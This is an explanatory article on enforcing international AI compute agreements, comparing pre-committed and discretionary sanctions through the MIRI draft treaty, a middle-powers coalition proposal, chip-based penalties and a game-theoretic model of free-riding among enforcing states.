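# Promised or Optional Sanctions: Joint Enforcement of International Agreements on AI Compute

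## AI compute agreements and the choice between promised and optional sanctions

An AI compute agreement is a treaty or similar pact under which states limit or monitor the computing power that companies and laboratories use to train and run AI systems. Supporters fear that the most capable models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control, and they doubt that any state will restrain its own AI development while its rivals continue theirs. Researchers and campaign groups have published several drafts, but no government has yet brought one into force.

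Members of an AI compute agreement need a way to respond when one of them, the defector, breaks it. Under pre-committed enforcement, the other members promise before any breach to impose stated penalties once a stated condition is met. The event or formal finding that brings the penalties into force is the trigger. Under discretionary enforcement, each member decides after a breach whether and how to take part in the punishment. Either kind of enforcement is joint when several members penalise the same defector for the same breach. No compute agreement has yet had to deal with a defector, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from economic sanctions, budget rules and trade disputes, and some of these analogies fit AI compute better than others.

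### Compute and thresholds

Compute is processing power, and for modern AI it comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total FLOP that go into training a model measure the size of the training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running flat out for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would perform

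10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Real runs on such a cluster fall well short of that figure, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids or monitors a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, that drafters can set it as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP/s). It is easier to prove that a facility exceeds a speed, because inspectors need little more than a count of its chips, whereas proving that someone exceeded a total requires knowing what a cluster did over weeks or months.

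Drafters concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI, such as datasets and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to withhold. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons for starting with compute: frontier AI requires it, large installations are visible, suppliers can refuse to deliver it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies control it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Production of new chips depends on so few plants that members could, in the worst case, halt it. Koopmanschap and Barten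 judge that a secret plant for frontier chips is not feasible at present because of the size and complexity it would require.

Buyers also need to keep buying chips, because the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. At that pace, a cluster large enough for a frontier run today would supply about a sixteenth of what a frontier run requires in two years. A state that lost its suppliers would therefore fall behind, but gradually. The chips already in its data centres would keep working, so a supply ban is a poor way to stop a training run that has already begun.

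The count of existing chips is also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It identified the buildings for only 15% of the stock, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The cluster in the calculation above is therefore near the limit of reliable satellite detection. As algorithms improve and dangerous training runs need less compute, an agreement would have to lower its threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

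### The penalties

The most direct penalty is to stop selling the defector AI chips. Members can extend the ban to spare parts and maintenance for the machines it already owns, and to chip-making equipment, without which it would struggle to build its own chip industry. They also have to restrict cloud access, since a developer can rent processors in another country over the internet. Even then, the defector could rent them from a non-member, a state that never joined the agreement and is free to ignore the ban. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which providers would sell large-scale compute only to certified developers from participating countries, so losing the certificate would serve as a penalty.

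Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would build the penalty into the hardware through kill-switches, which would let an authority disable chips remotely. Unlike a supply ban, a kill-switch would affect chips that a defector already has. It would also give whoever controls it considerable power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) advises requiring several parties to approve the use of any tool that both checks compliance and enforces it.

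Members can also impose penalties unrelated to chips, such as raising tariffs, banning other trade, freezing assets or shutting the defector's banks out of payment systems. They can withdraw any benefits the agreement provides, such as shared safety research or access to a common pool of computing power. Withdrawing benefits works only on states that need them, and a country with its own frontier laboratories would lose little if it were excluded from a regional computing pool.

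These penalties hurt some members much more than others. A halt to chip sales takes revenue from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, while a country that sells no chips or chip-making tools loses almost nothing by voting for it. A member's exposure is what it stands to lose by joining a sanction, through both lost trade and the defector's retaliation. Retaliation can also affect states that did not provoke it. When China answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, it cut supplies to other countries as well as the United States, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Members with high exposure often ask for a carve-out, an exemption that lets them keep some of the trade the sanction forbids.

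### Three decisions inside one clause

An enforcement clause has to settle who decides that a breach has occurred (the finding of breach), who chooses the penalty, and who must carry it out. Drafters can fix each of these in advance or leave it open, so sanctions can be automatic in some respects and discretionary in others. The four invented clauses below run from the most discretionary to the most pre-committed.

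| Invented clause | Finding of breach | Choice of penalty | Duty to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A member that believes another has exceeded the threshold may take such measures as it thinks fit." | Each member | Each member | None |
| "If the inspectorate reports a run above the threshold, members shall meet within 30 days to consider a response." | Inspectorate | Open | Only a duty to meet |
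| "If two-thirds of the council find a breach, the council shall choose a penalty from Annex A, and every member shall apply it." | Council, by vote | Council, from a fixed list | Every member |
| "On the inspectorate's report of a run above the threshold, every member shall stop sales of AI chips and cloud services to the state responsible for two years." | Inspectorate | Fixed in the text | Every member |

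Small changes in wording move a clause a long way along this scale. If the council needed two-thirds of its votes to stop a penalty rather than to start one, a divided council would impose the penalty instead of doing nothing, even with the same members and the same annex.

One loose term can also make a promised sanction optional in practice. For example, an agreement might say that every member "shall stop chip sales to any state that breaks this agreement" but name no body to decide whether a state has done so. The clause reads like a strict obligation, but a government that wants to keep selling can do so without breaking its promise by declaring itself unconvinced by the evidence.

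An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence and strategy, outlines a possible agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which puts the arrangement closer to promised than optional sanctions. The example is deliberately demanding and is meant to expose problems of verification, not to serve as a model for a real treaty.

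### The case for promising and the case for waiting

Promised sanctions should deter cheating better than optional ones because they leave less to bargain over. If the penalty depends on later decisions by a dozen governments, a government tempted to cheat can work on each of them, offering one supplier a large order and threatening another's mineral imports. Promised sanctions also come sooner. The run in the calculation above lasts 100 days, so if members need four months to agree on a response, the model will be finished before they act. Optional sanctions invite second-order free-riding, in which a member leaves others to bear the burden of punishing a defector but shares the benefit. South Korea, for example, will hesitate to stop exporting memory chips if it expects the American producer, Micron, to pick up the orders, and every other supplier can reason the same way. A duty that binds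 all suppliers on the same day removes much of this opportunity, and it lets members agree on compensation for the most exposed before anyone knows who will defect.

Those who prefer optional sanctions worry first about mistakes. War on the Rocks recalls the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. If a seismograph reading had automatically triggered a penalty, an earthquake could have set it off. Violations of a compute agreement can also be unclear. A developer can split a run across several companies or countries, so that nobody is sure whom to punish, and a better algorithm can produce a dangerous model from a run that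 stays below the threshold. Automatic penalties could also escalate a dispute, because the most likely defectors include nuclear powers and large trading partners, and a penalty that nobody can hold back leaves no room to accept a quiet offer to shut the project down. Finally, the states that matter most may refuse to sign. War on the Rocks points out that a state which expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to accept even monitoring, let alone a promise of punishment. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

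The risk of punishing a state by mistake is a weaker objection to promised sanctions when the trigger is easy to verify. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation. It is much easier to establish whether a state let inspectors in than what its chips were computing at a given time, so an automatic penalty for refusal carries less risk of error. But states would then dispute whether the request for access was reasonable. The same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a government with nothing illicit to hide may still have good reasons to keep foreigners out. Escalation and reluctance to sign are harder to address through drafting, because they result from the defector's power rather than the quality of the evidence.

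### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments discussed AI a great deal in the autumn of 2026, but nothing they agreed or proposed carries an agreed penalty for a breach, and most of it does not yet define a breach.

The most important talks are between the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). (The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name.) They reached no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. Before the leaders met again in November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported an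 investor's remark that the channel's value would depend on what counts as an "incident" and who sits at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

At the November meeting in Shenzhen, the United States and China reached an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on television on 20 November. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no text to hold either side to. It also doesn't limit compute. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that in the same week Washington tightened its controls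 on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Washington imposed these controls on its own, without a joint agreement.

The wider proposals are newer and looser. On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The proposal at the summit closest to a sanction came from French President Emmanuel Macron, who argued in a video message that access to markets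 should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies had signed earlier that month (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). No group of states has adopted his suggestion as a rule.

Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. It sets no compute threshold and no consequence for a state that ignores the guardrails. Britain is aiming for a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States would have to agree, but Trump wrote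 in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope that Washington and Beijing will now accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race", a Greek version of an article in Foreign Affairs, dated 3 December), he proposes a realistic near-term step: a new international body to set AI standards, modelled in part on the boards that govern global finance.

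## Two draft AI agreements with opposite answers

Two draft agreements from late 2025 aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at every cognitive task, but they differ on whether members must punish a defector. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wrote a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would decide for itself whether to punish a defector. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, designed an agreement for middle powers, countries that cannot seriously compete with either superpower in AI. Its members would promise to impose listed penalties together.

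### How the MIRI draft handles a complaint

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre approve it in writing, and smaller runs need no permission. The ban is strict by current standards, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025.

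An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it can admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips and monitors how data centres use them.

A member that suspects a breach notifies the accused state and the Council. Under Article XI, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this step, allows ten days. A dissatisfied complainant can ask the Council to order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The accused must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. Article X allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one member's territory, and both the accused and the complainant must approve the inspection team.

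Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before acting alone. But the deadlines apply only to the accused, so the Council could take months to decide without breaking any rule.

If the Council finds a violation, Article XI allows it to require extra monitoring, require the defector to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "Protective Actions", which range up to military force. The two requirements bind the defector, but no article obliges the other members to follow a call or a recommendation, so sanctions remain discretionary even after the Council has found a violation.

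The Council may never get that far if the accused is one of its own members. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions and makes no exception for an accused member. Article X repeats the consensus rule for challenge inspections, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own data centres. A lawyer might argue that a finding of breach needs no consensus because it reacts to a complaint and so isn't "proactive". That would make little difference at first, because a majority of a two-member Council requires both members. If the Council grew, the consensus rule would give each new member a veto that it could use to protect itself or an ally.

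### Permission to act alone

Article XII allows any member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules to take Protective Actions without the Council's prior approval, provided they are necessary and proportionate. The member may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish what it is targeting and when it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but this review also requires consensus, so the United States could block a finding that an American strike went too far.

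A definition in Article II makes Article XII easier to use. Unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so nobody has to prove what the defector intended. Crossing the compute threshold therefore permits other members to act under Article XII, but does not require them to.

In return, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. Article XII lists trade restrictions among the steps that come before Protective Actions, so the promise, read literally, protects a member that bombs a data centre but not one that stops selling chips to the country hosting it. This gap is probably a drafting accident, since MIRI describes sanctions as the lowest level of Protective Actions in a post about states outside the agreement. It would still need fixing, because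 governments use trade bans far more readily than air strikes. The promise also binds a defector that is still a member, but a state that has broken a ban on superintelligence is unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate.

The right to act alone is most valuable to states with strong armed forces and cyber units. The United States and China could threaten each other's data centres, which partly makes up for the veto each holds in the Council. Each would also run its own verification effort and receive everything the Technical Body learns. South Korea and the Netherlands could realistically impose only trade measures, and no article compensates them for the exports they would lose. If a superpower broke the agreement, these two states would have to confront it without the Council's backing or wait for the other superpower to act.

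MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) helps explain why the draft contains so few promises to punish. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Nazi Germany. These alliances exist to defeat an enemy that is already a threat, whereas a mutual defence pact such as NATO is meant to deter an attack. MIRI argues that some governments and companies find superintelligence so tempting that no penalty would deter them, so other states must make projects to build it impossible to complete.

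This reasoning depends on members sharing the same fear. But in MIRI's own scenario, one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, the other has enough doubt to hesitate, and views elsewhere range from support to open hostility. A half-convinced government has an obvious reason to leave punishment to others. The wartime comparison also fits poorly with the commentary on Article XII, in which Scher and colleagues call deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness. If deterrence matters that much, a defector should be able to predict how the other members will respond, but the draft provides little basis for that prediction.

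### The binding rules on chip sales

The MIRI draft does contain one joint penalty that members could not opt out of, although it appears among the rules on chip supply. Article VI forbids members to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment without authorisation. The Technical Body would normally approve chip sales between members, but it could stop doing so after a breach, and all suppliers would then have to stop deliveries. Each sale of chip-making equipment needs the consensus of the Council, so either superpower could block the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to a defector by withholding consent.

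The chip rule is weaker against the superpowers because each can veto the Technical Body's decisions. China, for example, could veto a refusal to approve chip sales to China. It is unclear whether that veto would count as an approval, but even if it did, no article forces an American company to sell.

Taiwan would bear much of the cost of a chip ban but would have no seat or vote on the Council. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, because of its disputed status, declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its factories would then follow the Council's decisions.

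A state that broke the agreement could not escape enforcement by withdrawing. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues found no past withdrawal clause that went this far, and they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government set on building superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips first, but its refusal would be easy to see and would give the other members months of warning that they would not get from a secret project.

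Members have weaker obligations when the offender is a non-member. They must presumptively deny it chips and chip-making equipment, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft explains that they need not themselves enforce the ban against non-members. They only have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others.

### The middle-powers proposal

In Conjecture and ControlAI's view, no middle power can win the race to superintelligence or persuade either AI superpower, the United States or China, to stop. Its remaining option is to side with one of them and hope that the winner respects its independence, a gamble they call the "Vassal's Wager". They argue that a large enough coalition could do better by making it costly for a superpower to stay out of it.

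The coalition would need technical rules, and the proposal suggests a framework such as Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, which cover training limits, chip tracking and restrictions on research. The proposal adds a way to press other states into accepting that framework. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also agree on a list of red lines for AI research, each with a countermeasure. As the research grew more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act "in unison", much as Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant required League members to do.

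The promise does not extend to war. The coalition would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence, but would not have to use it. The middle-powers proposal is therefore as permissive as the MIRI draft on military force, but the two differ on economic penalties.

The agreement would come into force once its signatories held at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Its drafters chose thresholds that they think are high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough for a coalition to reach without one. Early signatories can show they are willing to join but don't have to sanction anyone until then, which protects them from retaliation while they are few. The population threshold also prevents rich countries from starting the agreement alone. The European Union,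 for example, has less than 6% of the world's people and would need a partner such as India.

The paper gives two reasons for acting together. Outsiders would know in advance what they must not do, and any retaliation would fall on the whole coalition instead of on whichever country moved first. To punish every participant in a thirty-country embargo, a superpower would have to harm its trade with all thirty.

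It could also choose to punish only one or two. A reader of the proposal objected that the United States has many ways to put pressure on individual middle powers and could make early defection attractive, and that China has its own methods. Amadori, replying on the proposal's behalf, called this a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. Amadori suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Ultimately, though, the coalition would depend on governments being deeply convinced of the danger, including the danger that one superpower would dominate the world permanently. Amadori thought a government would be difficult to tempt if it expected its state to be dismantled even in the best outcome of the race.

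Heavier penalties for defectors would still depend on the remaining members to impose them. If Washington offered Japan lower tariffs for dropping out of an embargo, the other members would have to punish Japan as well as the United States, and Washington could make each of them a similar offer. The coalition would therefore depend on its members' conviction, as MIRI's wartime alliance does, but the middle-powers proposal asks governments to give up their discretion before anyone has tested how convinced they are.

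Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the proposal for its honesty about what such a coalition would take, but considers it impossible to sell to governments. Leicht describes it as an all-in strategy "with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", aimed at governments that are already overstretched and fear American retaliation. Leicht accepts that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but says that using it would be economically suicidal. This is a serious problem for promised sanctions on compute, because the coalition would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan more than it needed most other members, and a superpower would have every reason to concentrate its threats and offers on them.

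The authors accept that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach, because it may absorb enormous losses for a chance of total victory. Amadori expects the coalition would have to impose at least some of its penalties, and sees the harshest economic ones as a way to slow the superpowers while middle powers build a military deterrent. A government deciding whether to join should therefore not assume that promising sanctions will spare it the cost of imposing them.

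### One breach under both texts

Suppose that a member is training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times the MIRI limit and about as much as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights it has published. On 10,000 H100 chips working at half their peak speed, the run would take

5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁴) = 10⁶ seconds,

or a little under 12 days. It would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP early on the third day.

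If another member noticed at that moment and complained under Article XI, the accused could wait until the eighth day to explain itself. Even if the Council then ordered an inspection immediately, inspectors might not get in until the ninth day, with about three days of training left. The complainant could save time by requesting an inspection under Article X from the start. But if the Council needed two weeks to reach a consensus, the inspection would come too late either way.

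The table compares what the other members must and may do. It assumes that the defector has no seat on the MIRI draft's Council and that the middle-powers coalition has adopted the same limit and made exceeding it a red line.

| Other members | MIRI draft | Middle-powers proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Report the run if they discover it; sell AI chips and chip-making equipment only with authorisation; refrain from reprisals against a member that takes Protective Actions | Impose the penalty tied to that red line, together with all other members |
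| May | Complain; request an inspection; restrict trade, freeze assets or refuse visas; take Protective Actions as a last resort | Claim a right of self-defence in an extreme case |
| May refuse | To join sanctions that the Council calls for; to take Protective Actions | To use force |

The reporting duty comes from Article IV, which requires a member that discovers an illegal run to report it "and halt this training run". Taken literally, this would oblige the Netherlands to stop a run in another country. Scher and colleagues presumably meant runs on a state's own territory, since Article XII treats action abroad as optional.

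Under the MIRI draft, the Dutch government must prevent ASML from shipping lithography machines to the defector unless the Council approves, but it may continue all other trade even if the Council has called for sanctions. Under the middle-powers proposal, it must apply whatever penalty the agreement attaches to the red line. If that penalty is a broad embargo, Dutch companies immediately lose the whole market, and the government breaks the agreement if it exempts them. The Dutch government's obligations therefore depend on how the negotiators classify this breach. They could treat it as a modest overrun that calls for tighter export controls, or as an attempt at superintelligence that calls for complete isolation.

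States that promise to act together also need a shared finding that a breach has occurred. In the MIRI draft, the Council makes that finding under Article XI, which the middle-powers paper does not suggest borrowing. The paper does suggest borrowing Article IV, which relies on American and Chinese inspectors to approve monitored runs. A coalition without the superpowers would have to provide its own inspectors and choose a body to decide when a state has breached the agreement.

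The reported run is five times the limit, so even if inspectors had overestimated it by a factor of three, it would still have exceeded the limit, at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if they had reported 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and made the same mistake, the true figure would be half the limit, and thirty countries would be sanctioning an innocent state. The MIRI draft is safer in that case because members can wait for better evidence, although a guilty member would gain the same extra time.

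If China is the defector, the MIRI draft lets it block the inspection and probably the finding as well, so the Council never calls for sanctions. The United States can still restrict trade or take Protective Actions on its own evidence, and the other members have promised not to retaliate for those actions. Under the middle-powers proposal, China cannot avoid the penalty by not joining, because the red lines apply to non-members too. But the members would be sanctioning one of their largest trading partners, possibly without American help.

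The limit would also have to fall quickly to keep up with better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in two years a developer could match today's 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP run with about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the banned level. The MIRI draft therefore lets the head of the Technical Body change the limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. In an agreement with promised sanctions, this power would be much greater, and governments might well refuse to delegate it, because whoever lowered the limit would also decide when every member had to impose an embargo.

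### Penalties built into the chips

Hardware could leave governments with fewer decisions to make after a breach. The MIRI draft already allows remote deactivation as a verification method, but it gives control of it to the Executive Council, where an accused superpower has a veto. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the articles. The United States and China could install off-switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. States could also require new chips to carry a lock that disables them unless several governments keep renewing their licence. A simpler option would be to place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the agreement.

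An off-switch leaves the defector's chips running until someone decides to shut them down, so enforcement is still discretionary. Under a licence, the chips stop unless enough governments agree to continue, so a hesitant member helps to punish the defector by not signing. The licence period would have to be short, however. A 90-day licence could easily outlast the 12-day run in the example, while a weekly licence would come up for renewal at least once after the run had passed the limit, giving the other members a chance to stop it.

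These penalties would spare suppliers some of the immediate export losses of a trade ban, but the defector could still retaliate against the states that refused to renew. The penalties would also create a new risk for compliant members. If every licensing state had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut down chip-dependent hospitals or banks in another country, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Requiring three approvals out of five, for example, would prevent one state from doing this alone, but it would also let three allies of a defector keep its chips running.

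The technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes the state would face major consequences if caught. A government that had openly left the agreement would no longer worry about being caught and could take its time dismantling its chips, so controls meant to enforce penalties would have to be stronger than those meant to detect secret cheating.

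### Deliberately vague thresholds

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would combine shared control of hardware with threats from individual states. A new international organisation would concentrate most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities. Both the organisation and each participating state could halt dangerous AI development, by means ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. No single party could then veto enforcement, but any participant could also start a confrontation.

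Before such an organisation exists, the proposal advises France, Britain, the European Union or any other willing states to announce when they might intervene against a dangerous AI project. It recommends "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds and argues that announcing them early in the race is safer than announcing them late. The vagueness makes some sense, because a precise limit of 10²⁴ FLOP encourages a developer to stop just short of it, and a government that has only warned of consequences for "destabilising" AI development can still accept a quiet retreat.

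Vague thresholds are much less useful for joint enforcement. France might act on the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP run while Germany, with more exports at stake, did not, and the defector would have good reason to encourage the disagreement. The middle-powers proposal uses clear red lines so that members can act at the same time, but with such lines a developer also knows how far it can go without penalty.

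## Why members may not punish a breach, and what a promise changes

A government can want an agreement enforced but still decline to help enforce it. A hypothetical numerical example shows why, and how much a promise can change the outcome.

Suppose that breaking a compute agreement is worth 100 to a defector, in arbitrary units, and that inspectors detect a breach with probability 0.9. Five other members, A to E, can impose sanctions, at a cost to each that depends on its exposure. Each gains 8 by joining in, mainly through goodwill from the others and a reputation for keeping its word.

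| Member | Harm to the defector | Cost to the member | Gain from joining | Net result of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 | 8 | −7 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| E | 10 | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| All five | 120 | 42 | 40 | −2 |

If all five join, the potential defector expects to lose 0.9 × 120 = 108, which is more than the 100 it hopes to gain, so it complies. If either D or E drops out, the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 110 = 99, just below the expected gain, and the penalty no longer deters the breach. Deterrence can also fail if the inspectors become a little less effective, because even the full penalty deters only while the chance of detection stays above 100/120, or about 83%.

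When each member decides for itself after a breach whether to join the sanctions, A, B and C stay out because each would lose more than it gained by joining. D and E join, but the expected loss they can threaten is only 0.9 × 20 = 18. The defector can calculate this in advance, so it breaches the agreement.

A, B and C respect the limit themselves but leave the punishment to others, which is second-order free-riding. A decides whether to impose sanctions after the defector has already acted, and only the 8 depends on that decision. If A's sanctions discourage later cheating, all five members benefit, whether or not they helped.

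A can do nearly half of the total harm, and it also loses the most, as a major chip supplier would. But a member's losses don't depend only on how much harm it can do. C loses 12 to inflict 20, while E loses only 2 to inflict 10. C might be a country that sells the defector little but depends on it for minerals. D and E would willingly vote for sanctions, but they account for only a sixth of the harm, so their votes would matter little.

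### A threat that loses its purpose

If the threat of joint punishment prevents a breach, it costs the members nothing, because they never impose sanctions or pay their shares of the 42. Once a defector has trained its model, carrying out the threat means paying for sanctions that cannot undo the training. The threat is therefore worth making before a breach but not worth carrying out afterwards, a problem economists call time inconsistency. A government can sincerely intend to punish when it signs and still have good reason to change its mind five years later.

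The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, as long as its opponent knows it has done so. The usual illustration is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Members of a treaty can similarly bind themselves by law to punish a breach, but a treaty is a weaker constraint than a burned bridge because a government can still refuse to comply. The promise therefore helps only if breaking it would harm the government that made it.

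In a 1997 article on signals in foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon called this kind of commitment "tying hands". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that such a commitment adds a penalty only if the government breaks its word. The paper applies the idea to a pledge by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and finds that such a pledge is hard to make believable. The reputation a country would lose by breaking its word may be small next to what powerful AI could offer it, and later leaders may not share the goals of those who made the pledge.

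Promised sanctions have the same weaknesses. An election may replace member A's ministers between signing and the first breach. And if the defector's new model makes it a much more useful partner or a more dangerous enemy, a reputation worth 8 will not be enough to make A keep its promise.

The defector does not even need to be confident that the promise will fail. Say that it expects the members to keep their promise with probability *q*, and otherwise to fall back on their own interests. Its expected loss is then

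108*q* + 18(1 − *q*),

which exceeds 100 only if *q* is above 0.91. A one-in-ten doubt is enough to undo the deterrent. Real governments have given rivals better reasons than that to doubt them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an assessment of whether great powers would sabotage each other's work on superintelligence, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might take a serious one for a bluff.

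### Penalties for staying out

Members can make the promise more believable by penalising those that break it. A loses 7 by joining the sanctions, B loses 2 and C loses 4, so each does better to join if the penalty for staying out is larger than its loss. A uniform penalty of 8 brings in all five members and restores the defector's expected loss of 108. If that deters the defector, no member has to impose sanctions or be penalised for staying out.

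The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea by computer simulation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Simulated players could cheat, and any player who noticed could punish the cheat, though doing so lowered the punisher's own score. Strategies that did well spread to the next generation. Players who left punishment to others did better, so willingness to punish tended to die out, and cheating then spread. When players could also punish those who had seen cheating and let it pass, a norm against cheating took hold. Axelrod's players had many generations in which to learn and were equally powerful, whereas states have little time to learn and differ in power. If A is a superpower that buys most of D's exports, for example, D is unlikely to penalise A.

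Somebody also has to impose the penalty for absence. If penalising A costs B money, B has the same reason to hold back as A had, and a further penalty on B only passes the problem to C. Members can avoid this regress with a penalty that pays those who impose it. For example, each member could leave a bond of 8 with a neutral bank on joining, and a member that failed to apply the sanctions would forfeit its bond to the members that did. The agreement would still need someone to rule on whether A had failed to apply the sanctions.

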